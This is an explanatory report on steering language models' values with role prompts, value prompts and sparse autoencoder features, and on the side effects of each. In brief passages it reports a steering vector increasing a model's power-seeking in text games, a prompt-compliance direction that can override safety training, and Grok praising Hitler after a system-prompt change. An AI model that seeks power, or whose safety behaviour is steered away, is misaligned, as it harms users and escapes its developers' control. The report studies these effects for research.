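# Steering the values of language models with sparse autoencoder features and role prompts, and the side effects of each

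## What does it mean to steer a language model's values?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers train the ones behind chatbots to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no correct answer. If someone asks whether to take the better-paid job or the one near an ageing parent, any recommendation gives some considerations more weight than others. Researchers treat consistent patterns in this weighting as the model's values. Steering those values means deliberately shifting them while the model runs, without retraining it. One way is to describe a person in the prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. Another is to change some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Both methods tend to change other values unintentionally. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*,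 Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama3-8B-IT, and judged changing the internal numbers to be more precise.

### Values as patterns in answers

In this report, a model's value is a measurable tendency in what it writes, rather than a conviction, as in everyday speech. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and counted as a value any normative consideration that appears to guide a response. They judged this from the responses alone and made no claim about the model's internals. For example, if a user complains that a job does not fit, a suggestion to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the mismatch to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". In 308,210 conversations that called for judgement, they found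 3,307 distinct values.

A model's *value orientation* is a number that measures how far its answers favour a given value. A model can score high on Empathy, for example, whether or not it feels anything. From here on, raising or lowering a value means raising or lowering this number.

### Schwartz's circle

Most of this research borrows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. The theory names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

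The theory is useful for steering because it describes how the ten values relate. Schwartz arranges them in a circle based on how acting on one affects the others, and neighbouring values share a motivation. Achievement (personal success by society's standards) sits next to power (status and control over people and resources). The two are compatible because someone who pursues success usually strengthens their social position too. Benevolence (care for the welfare of the people one is close to) lies across the circle from achievement and conflicts with it, since seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others who need it.

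Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this pattern of compatibility and conflict in samples from 67 nations, although people differ a great deal in which values they put first. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values, and the analyses in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) largely supported the predicted order.

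The circle also lends itself to arithmetic. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, use a version with 20 values, place them at equal steps of 18 degrees, and take the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity:

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Here *k* is the number of steps between two values, counted the shorter way around the circle. Neighbours get about 0.95, values a quarter-turn apart get 0, and exact opposites get −1. If a model's values followed the same circle, increasing achievement would also increase power and decrease benevolence, and we could predict these changes from the diagram. But the theory describes people, so it is far from certain that a model's values follow the circle.

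People can hold conflicting values and pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings (Schwartz, 2022). A single answer to a single question cannot separate the values in this way, so it has to favour some over others, which makes it possible to measure priorities with a questionnaire.

### From a questionnaire to a score

*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collects 453 values from 44 psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires ask people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I dislike unpredictable situations." Many chatbots reply that, as an AI, they have no such traits, so Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each statement as a request for advice, such as "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" Each question has an agreement label, which is 1 if a yes favours the value and −1 if a yes goes against it.

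In the original scoring, GPT-4 Turbo rates each answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes), flips the rating where the label is −1, and averages the results. Ren and colleagues tested six models this way, and all six scored similarly on one of Schwartz's own questionnaires. Benevolence scored between 9 and 10, Achievement between 4.5 and 5.5, and Power between 1.3 and 4. A model therefore scores higher on some values than others before anyone steers it, and the lower-scoring values have more room to rise.

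Kang and colleagues use the same questions with a coarser score. Their prompt tells the model to answer according to its values, shows it two worked examples with opposite conclusions, and asks for a short thought followed by a yes or a no. A simple rule then sorts the answers. An answer that begins with "yes" or "sure" counts as yes, one that begins with "no" counts as no, and openings such as "unsure" or "I cannot" count as unsure. Where the rule finds no match, another model, GPT-4o, decides. An answer that favours the value scores +1, an answer against it −1, and an unsure answer 0. The value orientation is the average. With $r_i$ for the answer to question *i* (1 for yes, −1 for no, 0 for unsure) and $l_i$ for its agreement label, the score for a value with *N* questions is:

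$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i\, r_i$$

It runs from −1, where every answer goes against the value, to +1, where every answer favours it.

The table gives a worked example with five questions about Achievement. The first two questions, and the reversal of their answers, come from an example in which Kang and colleagues changed a single internal feature of the model. The other three are invented.

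| Question | Label | Answer before | Score | Answer after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I continue until everything is perfect? | 1 | yes | +1 | no | −1 |
| Should I hang around doing nothing? | −1 | no | +1 | yes | −1 |
| Should I set myself goals I might miss? | 1 | yes | +1 | yes | +1 |
| Should I be content with average results? | −1 | unsure | 0 | unsure | 0 |
| Should I give up my weekends to get ahead? | 1 | no | −1 | no | −1 |
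| **Value orientation** | | | **+0.4** | | **−0.4** |

Steering lowered Achievement by 0.8. In the first two rows, one answer changed from yes to no and the other from no to yes, but both changes were away from Achievement. The labels matter because a method that only made the model more likely to say yes would move the scores on these two questions in opposite directions, and the changes would cancel.

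The score is also coarse. Fully reversing one answer moves it by 0.4 when a value has five questions and by 0.1 when it has 20. An orientation of 0 can come from a model that is unsure every time or from one whose answers split evenly. Partly for such reasons, Kang and colleagues kept only values with more than 20 questions, which left 17 of the 453. Only Achievement shares a name with one of Schwartz's ten values. The rest include Empathy, Resilience, Aesthetic, Religious and Uncertainty Avoidance, along with Social Cynicism and Anxiety Disorder, which few people would call values. Ren and colleagues concede that some of their dimensions describe states more than values. There are also doubts about how well any questionnaire captures a model's behaviour in other settings.

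### The residual stream

Prompts work from the outside. To see how the other method works, one needs a rough picture of what happens between question and answer.

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. After *L* layers it is simply a sum:

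$$x_L = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting list and each $\Delta$ is what one layer added. The stream does no computing of its own. It is the channel through which layers pass information to one another, and it may hold hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Someone steering the model can add to the stream too, and later layers will take that addition as input along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues note that anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a change made in a middle layer can still affect the model's final words.

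### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The difficulty is knowing what to add. A single number inside a model rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, while one concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing it. It is a small separate network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of more intelligible parts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give it as two equations:

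$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies *x*, the model's internal list of numbers for one token (here, the residual stream), by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The resulting list, *a*, is longer than *x*. Each entry in *a* corresponds to one *feature*, and its value is that feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present.

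The second line is the decoder, which approximates the original list. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature *i* in the residual stream. The decoder's output is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of all the $a_i d_i$, so it combines a few directions from a large dictionary, each weighted by its $a_i$.

Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. Researchers train it on two demands that pull against each other: the rebuilt list should match the original, and few features should be active at once. In a common form, training minimises

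$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where λ sets the price of activity.

Without the second term, the dictionary would mean very little, because a dictionary with more directions than the list has numbers can rebuild the same list in endless ways. Take a stream of only two numbers, (3, 4), and three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild (3, 4) exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activation of 7, or with 5 of the third alone. The penalty favours the second option because its total activation is only 5. Over many tokens, the same penalty favours directions that match patterns the model uses repeatedly.

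In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Anthropic found features that respond to specific concepts. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. Others respond to immunology or to function calls in computer code.

### Feature steering, role prompts and side effects

*Feature steering* means raising or lowering the activation of such a feature and letting the model continue from there. In the two-number example, raising the third feature from 5 to 7 moves the stream from (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), further along the same direction. In a real model, steering changes the text the model produces. In the table above, changing one feature reversed both answers about Achievement. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* describes amplifying or dampening features as a very precise way to change a model's behaviour. That is easy to believe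 for a feature that represents a landmark, but it needs testing for values, because they are related to one another.

A *role prompt* adds text before the question without changing the model's internals. One of the roles in Kang and colleagues is Molly Lopez, a female energy manager with the personality type ESTP, one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. Her description doesn't mention any values. If Molly's answers favour Achievement more than the model's usual answers do, the shift comes from associations with such a person in the training text.

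The *target value* is the value someone tries to raise or lower, whichever method they use. A *side effect* is any change that steering causes in something else. Suppose Molly's role raises Achievement from 0.4 to 0.8, as intended, but also lowers Empathy from 0.6 to 0.2. The fall in Empathy is a side effect, as would be a rise in Social Cynicism or a drop in the model's accuracy at arithmetic. Side effects can be welcome or unwelcome.

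### Why not simply train the model?

Developers can already shape a model's values through preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and training adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training works well for a few broad aims, usually helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Kang and colleagues argue that it takes too much computing power, human feedback and time to be a practical way of adjusting a model towards each of the many human values on demand. Abootorabi and colleagues add that it scales poorly across cultures with different values.

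If each of 17 values can be raised, lowered or left alone, there are 3¹⁷ possible profiles, or about 129 million, which is too many to train a separate model for each. But a prompt or a feature setting can change between questions, and removing it restores the original model.

Steering a model's values also raises the question of whose values to train in. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, argue that a single policy for all users fails wherever a good answer depends on who is asking. Such cases are fairly common. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, a quarter of those seeking personal advice involved a conflict between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh surveyed 959 Americans with a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values, picked 152 sharply different profiles, and tried to fit a model's advice to each.

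Their results complicate the case against training. They compared prompts that named the relevant values with the same prompts plus one of two additions. The first was a set of steering vectors, which are directions computed from pairs of contrasting texts and added to the model's internal numbers. The second was a set of nineteen small trained add-ons, one for each value, attached to a model that otherwise stayed fixed. Both additions helped, and prompts with the trained add-ons did best. Nineteen add-ons are few enough to prepare in advance, so there is an option between full retraining and no training.

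Steering vectors are also hard to combine. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered towards only two values per question, because adding more than two vectors tended to weaken the effect of each and made the text more likely to lose coherence.

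## How does prompting a model into a role change its values?

Anyone who can message a chatbot can try to steer its values with a prompt, because prompting requires no access to the model's internals. It is harder to tell which part of the prompt caused a change, so Kang and colleagues put every question in the same template and vary only a short description of who is answering.

### The template, part by part

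The template begins with an instruction to answer "according to your values". Without it, a model could treat many of the questions as requests for neutral advice. The wording also matters for feature steering, because Kang and colleagues choose their features from those most active on the words "your values".

The biography comes next and, like Molly Lopez's, always has four entries: name, gender, job and Myers-Briggs type. Only the Myers-Briggs type describes character directly, and it covers how a person thinks and deals with others.

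Two worked examples follow, both for the question "Should I always be nice to others?" One answer is yes, with the thought that being nice brings a sense of accomplishment and a good mood, and the other is no, with the thought that people sometimes have to be tough to protect themselves. The examples show the model the format without suggesting that either answer is correct. They aren't perfectly neutral, since both thoughts appeal to the speaker's own interests, but every role gets the same pair, so the examples alone cannot explain why Molly's answers differ from another role's.

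The template ends with the new question and an instruction to write a thought, then answer yes or no, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The model writes the thought first, so the thought influences its answer. To check whether the answers matched the thoughts, Kang and colleagues classified the two separately. Before any feature steering, they disagreed in 18% of Gemma's responses and 15% of Llama's. These contradictions add noise to every value orientation.

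### Why 125 short biographies?

Free-form prompts can express the same idea in many ways, such as "You are an ambitious engineer" or "Answer as an engineer who wants to get ahead". If these two prompts gave different scores, it would be hard to tell whether the person described or the phrasing caused this. Kang and colleagues use a fixed set of entries, so they can compare roles directly.

Kang and colleagues' other reason comes from psychology, where researchers usually give one questionnaire to many people. The 125 roles stand in for those people. Their jobs and personalities vary enough for the answers to show which values tend to change together. Kang and colleagues later use this variation to infer a value causal graph, a diagram used to predict which values change when another does.

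The researchers used 100 roles to find patterns and another 25 to test them, with an empty biography for comparison. The first 100 roles answered questions from 70% of each value's set, and the test roles answered the other 30%. A pattern that holds for the test roles has therefore held for roles and questions that were not used to find it. However, the split makes the test scores even coarser. If a value has 21 questions, each test role answers only about six, so reversing one answer moves the score by a third of a point.

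### How much can a biography change?

A job title alone can shift a model's answers to questions about values. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 234 occupations, with prompts such as "You are an average human being working as an accountant". The models answered ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects including religion, trust, authority and national pride. Eren and colleagues placed the answers on a map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression.

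Averaged over the five models, roles in accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved the answers towards the secular end and away from self-expression. Design and counselling roles moved them towards self-expression, and religious roles towards tradition. So a user who gives a model the role of an accountant to make it careful with figures may also get more secular answers. Most occupations still stayed within a broadly Western region of the map. The shifts reflect what the models associate with each occupation, which may differ from what people in that occupation believe.

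*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real survey data on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Some prompts asked the model to play a person from a given country, and others asked it to forecast how people there would answer. Naming a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those of its real inhabitants. Forecasting moved answers towards the survey data most strongly in three of the four models, while role-play had a weaker or less stable effect. A model may therefore have more information about a group's values than it expresses when told to be a member of that group.

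Model size probably matters too. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) tested six kinds of prompt, including personas and direct instructions, on eight models, and found that prompts changed the value rankings of large models much more easily than those of small ones. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT are small, so the same 125 roles might change a larger model's values more.

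### Naming the value instead

A role prompt leaves the model to infer a person's values, whereas an explicit value instruction names and defines a value and specifies whether to favour it. Kang and colleagues add this instruction to a biography, in the same place in the template. In one example, a male IT maintenance engineer with the personality type ENFJ is "inclined to the value of 'Understanding'", which the prompt defines as the ability to see why people behave as they do and to forgive their wrongs. To lower a value, they replace "inclined" with "disinclined". They treat explicit instructions as an ideally effective way to steer a single value, although neither of their models always followed them.

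Naming a person's values seems to convey their priorities better than describing the person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that prompts naming the two values most relevant to a question matched people's value profiles better than prompts giving their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The two-value prompts also beat a list of the person's priorities across all 19 values, and worked even better when they included the relevant values the person cared little about.

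But an explicit instruction also has side effects. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave six models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes fictional people and asks how similar each one is to the respondent, on a scale from 1 to 6. Some prompts told the model to answer as a person devoted to one thing, such as protecting nature or obeying rules. The value that the prompt described scored highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle also scored high, and values on the far side scored lowest. In every model except Gemma-2-9B, the average scores rose and fell around the circle in a fairly regular wave, roughly as the cosine rule for the circle predicts. Many side effects of naming a value may therefore be predictable from the value itself.

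Giving the model a name or biography affects the relationships between its values less predictably than naming a value in the prompt. Rozen and colleagues tested names alone and short descriptions giving age, gender, job and hobby. They measured how far the relationships between values departed from those in human data, with 0 as a perfect match. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the least random setting, the distance was 0.18 when the prompt named a value, 0.47 for the descriptions and 0.60 for the names. The gap depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, with a more random setting, the distance was 0.11 when the prompt named a value, 0.16 for the descriptions and 0.12 for the names.

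### What a value prompt does inside the model

All these experiments compare answers, but different internal processes can produce the same answer. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model works in the same way when a prompt makes it favour a value as when it favours that value unprompted. They used 26,334 opening queries from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's ten values. For each value, they collected the model's answers both with the query alone and with a system prompt added (text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour). These prompts were drawn at random from a pool of 500 and included statements such as "You value Stimulation", with a definition of the value.

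GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. For each answer, Han and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all the tokens. They then subtracted the average for answers that did not express the value from the average for those that did:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{x}_{\text{not expressed}}$$

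Doing this separately for unprompted and prompted answers gives two steering vectors per value. The two vectors pointed in partly similar directions, so the next step was to separate what they shared from what was unique to each.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the vector was (3, 1) without the prompt and (3, −1) with it. Both vectors point mainly along the first axis, so their shared direction is (1, 0). They differ only in the second number, which the prompt changes from 1 to −1. Han and colleagues find the shared and differing directions in the full stream with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors.

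The steering tests used a stricter separation, removing from each vector the part that lies along the other. In the example, the unprompted vector becomes (0.6, 1.8), which is at right angles to (3, −1). If what remains of a vector still steers the model, that vector contains something useful that the other lacks.

### Testing the two vectors

The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Han and colleagues gave the model the Portrait Values Questionnaire without a value prompt, adding each vector to the residual stream at every token. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose the largest steering strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by fewer than five points. The table shows the average gain in the target value in English, across all ten values, on the 6-point scale.

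| Model | Steering strength | Unprompted vector | Prompted vector | Unprompted, overlap removed | Prompted, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | +1.86 | +2.44 | +0.23 | +1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | +1.22 | +1.73 | +0.26 | +1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | +0.80 | +0.65 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Both vectors raised the target value, and in the two larger models the prompted one raised it more. The same was true in English for four further models, including Gemma-2-9B, where the unprompted vector raised it by 0.85 and the prompted one by 2.11. Values that already scored high rose less. Outside the questionnaire, on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of text-based games, the prompted vector for Power increased Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking by 11.3%, and the unprompted one by 6.6%.

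The difference is clearest in the last two columns, where removing the overlap eliminates most of the unprompted vector's effect but less than half of the prompted vector's. Prompts therefore seem to rely on something outside the overlap as well. But this advantage may be specific to questionnaires. When Qwen2.5-7B answered in free text and GPT-4o rated the answers out of 10, what remained of each vector raised the target value by a similar amount, 0.57 for the unprompted vector and 0.52 for the prompted one.

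Han and colleagues conclude that the shared part carries the meaning of the value. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, amplifying neurons aligned with the shared direction raised the target value more than amplifying those unique to either condition. They also report, on weaker evidence, that the ten shared directions form something like Schwartz's circle. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 for the four broad groups of values, but random directions scored 0.56. For the ten separate values, the other two models did barely better than random.

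### More varied answers without a prompt

The part unique to unprompted answers is associated with more varied language. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the part unique to each kind of answer and measured how many of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct. The share was 40% for the unprompted part and 20% for the prompted part. The full vectors differed much less, at 36% and 34%, but they still led to different word choices. For Achievement, the unprompted vector often produced words like "work" and "project", while the prompted vector tended to produce "achievement", "growth" and "goals", so a prompted model tends to mention the value by name.

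The repetition under explicit prompts could simply be an echo of the prompt. To check, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that describe how a person behaves without naming the value. For Achievement, the prompt describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and sets demanding goals. These prompts, the closest in the study to a role prompt, recovered much of the variety. Adjusted for length, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.32 with explicit prompts, 0.40 with behavioural ones and 0.42 with the unprompted vector. But behavioural prompts didn't make the model work as it does unprompted. The range of words that the vector itself promotes stayed narrow, scoring 0.14 for explicit prompts, 0.16 for behavioural ones and 0.31 without a prompt, where higher means broader.

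### A built-in route to side effects

The part unique to prompted answers had little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values. If prompting added something specific to each value, the ten differences should point in unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity near 0. The average was 0.48, so prompting for Achievement and prompting for Tradition add much of the same thing.

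Han and colleagues interpret this common direction as compliance with the prompt, which fits how they built the vectors. Under a value prompt, the answers that express the value are also the ones that follow the prompt, so the subtraction captures both the value and compliance.

Steering along the common direction also affects tasks unrelated to values. When models were told to translate a sentence so that a person of ambiguous gender became a man or a woman, steering raised accuracy from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks with exact requirements, such as including certain keywords or using a set format, the same steering strength lowered Llama's accuracy from 30% to 15% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 21% to 10%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly, from 29% to 30%. The direction seems to make a model more inclined to go along with a prompt, but not better at carrying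 out precise instructions. The effect extends to safety-related tasks, where following the prompt can conflict with a model's safety training.

A value prompt can therefore cause side effects in two ways. It can change related values, as Rozen and colleagues found, and it can make the model more compliant in general, whichever value it names. So prompts for Tradition and Stimulation, which conflict on Schwartz's circle, should share some side effects that can't be predicted from the circle.

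Prompting can have unexpected results, and Han and colleagues give a public example. The chatbot Grok had a system prompt with instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it went on to praise Adolf Hitler. This behaviour went far beyond the wording of the instructions, though the example doesn't show which internal mechanism was responsible.

The same may apply to Molly Lopez, but this is an inference, because the prompts in these experiments name a value or describe behaviour that expresses it, and her biography does neither. Giving the model her biography is still a request to take on traits it would not otherwise have. If complying with that request also makes the model more compliant in general, giving Molly a different job would change the associations that come with her role but not the added compliance.

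## How are values steered by adjusting SAE features?

Unlike role prompting, feature steering requires access to the model's internals and an SAE trained on them. Researchers have published SAEs for several open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so experimenters usually don't need to train their own.

### From a layer to an answer

Steering with a feature takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Each SAE describes the residual stream at one layer, so this also settles which features are available.
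2. Choose a feature, and the tokens at which to change it.
3. Run the model up to that layer and change the feature's activation.
4. Let the remaining layers continue from the altered stream until the model has written its answer.

The size of the change follows from the decoder equation. If one feature's activation goes from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and the others stay the same, the rebuilt stream changes by

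$$\Delta x = (a_i' - a_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction.

An SAE's copy of the stream is never exact, which complicates step 3. For example, the SAE might rebuild the stream (3, 4) as (2.9, 4.2). Arad and colleagues feed the decoder's output back into the model, which therefore receives the rebuilding error along with the steering. This matters for measuring side effects, because the error alone can change an answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, keep the error out by adding the steering change to the original stream. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid the problem by comparing two rebuilt streams, one with the feature and one without it.

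### Adding, clamping and multiplying

Three common ways to set the new activation are to add a fixed amount to the old one, clamp it to a set level, or multiply it by a factor. The table shows the multiple of the feature's direction that each method adds to the residual stream.

| Activation before | Add 50 | Clamp to 50 | Multiply by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| 2.0 | +50 | +48 | +198 |
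| 5.0 | +50 | +45 | +495 |

Adding to a feature changes it by the same amount at every token, whether or not it was already active there. Clamping sets the feature to the same level at every token, so the change is smaller where it was already active. Clamping to 0 removes the feature.

Multiplying a feature's activation amplifies the feature where it is already present. An activation of 2.0 multiplied by 100 becomes 200, which adds 198 times the feature's direction. An activation of 0 stays at 0 with any multiplier, so multiplication cannot introduce a feature that the text has not activated. The steering is also uneven across tokens, because a token where the feature was at 5.0 changes two and a half times as much as one where it was at 2.0.

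The same steering strength can be tiny in one model and overwhelming in another because the length of the residual stream varies between models. At the layers they steered, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore amounts to 0.6% of the stream's length in the Qwen model and 29% in the Llama model. To account for this, Arad and colleagues set the strength as a multiple of the strongest activation that any feature reaches on the prompt, while others set it as a fraction of the stream's typical length. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an online article about steering with SAEs, reports that the best strength is about half a layer's typical activation and that the workable range around it is narrow.

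### Twenty-five features from two words

Kang and colleagues used published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2B-IT and layer 25 of Llama3-8B-IT. In each model, they took the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and raised them 100-fold, one at a time.

They multiplied the activations only at those two words. The biography, the worked examples and the question come later in the prompt, and the change reaches them through attention, the part of each layer that lets a token use information from earlier ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead shifted the residual stream at every token of the prompt and the answer.

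The chosen features are active on "your values", so multiplying them has an effect, but the selection rule doesn't show which value each feature will change. Kang and colleagues measured this by scoring the model on all 17 values with each of the 25 features adjusted, which gives 425 pairs of values and features to examine per model. They repeated this for 100 roles and an empty biography, producing 2,525 sets of scores per model. To steer a given value, one then looks for a feature that moved it in the right direction.

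Raising feature 1312 in Gemma-2B-IT lowered Achievement and reversed the first two answers in the earlier worked example. It also changed the model's stated reasons. Asked whether to hang around doing nothing, the unsteered model wrote that this sounded boring and unproductive. With feature 1312 raised, it wrote that doing nothing can help a person relax and clear their head. Asked whether to continue until everything is perfect, it went from praising perfectionism as good for personal growth to warning of unrealistic expectations.

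### Do the effects repeat?

A search through 425 pairs will turn up some striking effects by chance, so Kang and colleagues checked whether the effects reappeared with the 25 test roles and the questions they had set aside.

For each feature-value pair, the researchers recorded the shares of roles whose value orientation rose, fell or stayed the same. They then computed the cosine similarity between these three shares in the first set and in the test set. They also computed a noise ratio, which is low when a feature nearly always moves a value in the same direction and higher when it raises the value for some roles and lowers it for others.

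| Measure | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama3-8B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity per feature, ten selected features and values | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Mean similarity per feature, full results on 17 values | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Noise ratio per value, ten selected features and values | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Noise ratio per value, full results on 17 values | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
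| Thought and answer disagree, before steering | 18% | 15% |
| Thought and answer disagree, after steering | 20% | 15% |

This measure of similarity can be high even when an effect doesn't repeat. Suppose a feature raised a value for 60% of the first roles, lowered it for 10% and left 30% unchanged. If the test roles split evenly among these three outcomes, the similarity would still be 0.85. If the effect reversed, so that the value rose for 10% and fell for 60%, the similarity would be 0.46. A feature that changed nothing in either set would score 1. A mean of 0.94 is therefore decent evidence that an effect repeats, while 0.66 is weak evidence.

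Feature 1312 has the lowest mean similarity of any Gemma feature in the full results, at 0.75, but its similarity varies widely. It is 0.96 for Achievement and 0.99 for Anxiety Disorder, but only 0.23 for Social and 0.10 for Social Cynicism. Someone using the feature to lower Achievement could expect the same effect with a new role, but its side effects on Social Cynicism would be much harder to predict.

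Steering seems to change the model's reasoning along with its final yes or no. The last two rows of the table show that the reasoning and the answer disagree barely more often after steering. If steering scrambled only the answer, they should disagree much more often.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the changed answers to questions about one value moved in the same direction. Roughly one in five went against the majority. That is more consistent than chance, but by less than it seems, because random changes would usually produce a majority too. If five answers changed at random, about 1.6 of them would go against the majority on average.

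### Features that detect and features that drive

Kang and colleagues chose the features most active on "your values", which selects for what a feature responds to rather than how it affects the output. Arad and colleagues measured these two properties separately in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into scores for possible next tokens, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. A high score means that the feature detects those tokens in the text.

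The *output score* tests whether raising the feature makes the model write them. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the strongest activation on the prompt. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *p* is the token's probability, *r* its rank among all possible next tokens and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. A feature that lifts one of its tokens from almost nothing to the top of the ranking, with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.8.

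Two features show the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Raising it moderately did nothing useful, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Raising it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

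Across 100 random features from every layer, few scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of each model mostly detected input, and those in the last third mostly drove output. Features in between tended to score low on both. The few that scored high on both often steered oddly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They steered a model with each feature while it continued 50 sentence openings, then counted how many of the feature's listed tokens appeared. Each text contained 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens on average across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across only those scoring at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no difference. Part of the gain is due to layer, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 without any selection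 by score, but selecting by score still helped within those layers.

They then applied the filter to *AXBENCH*, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) on which simple baselines had steered better than SAEs. Each score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction.

| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
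| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared in their own rerun before they filtered any features. They suggest this may be because they sampled different instructions or because the model judging the texts was inconsistent. Compared with the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

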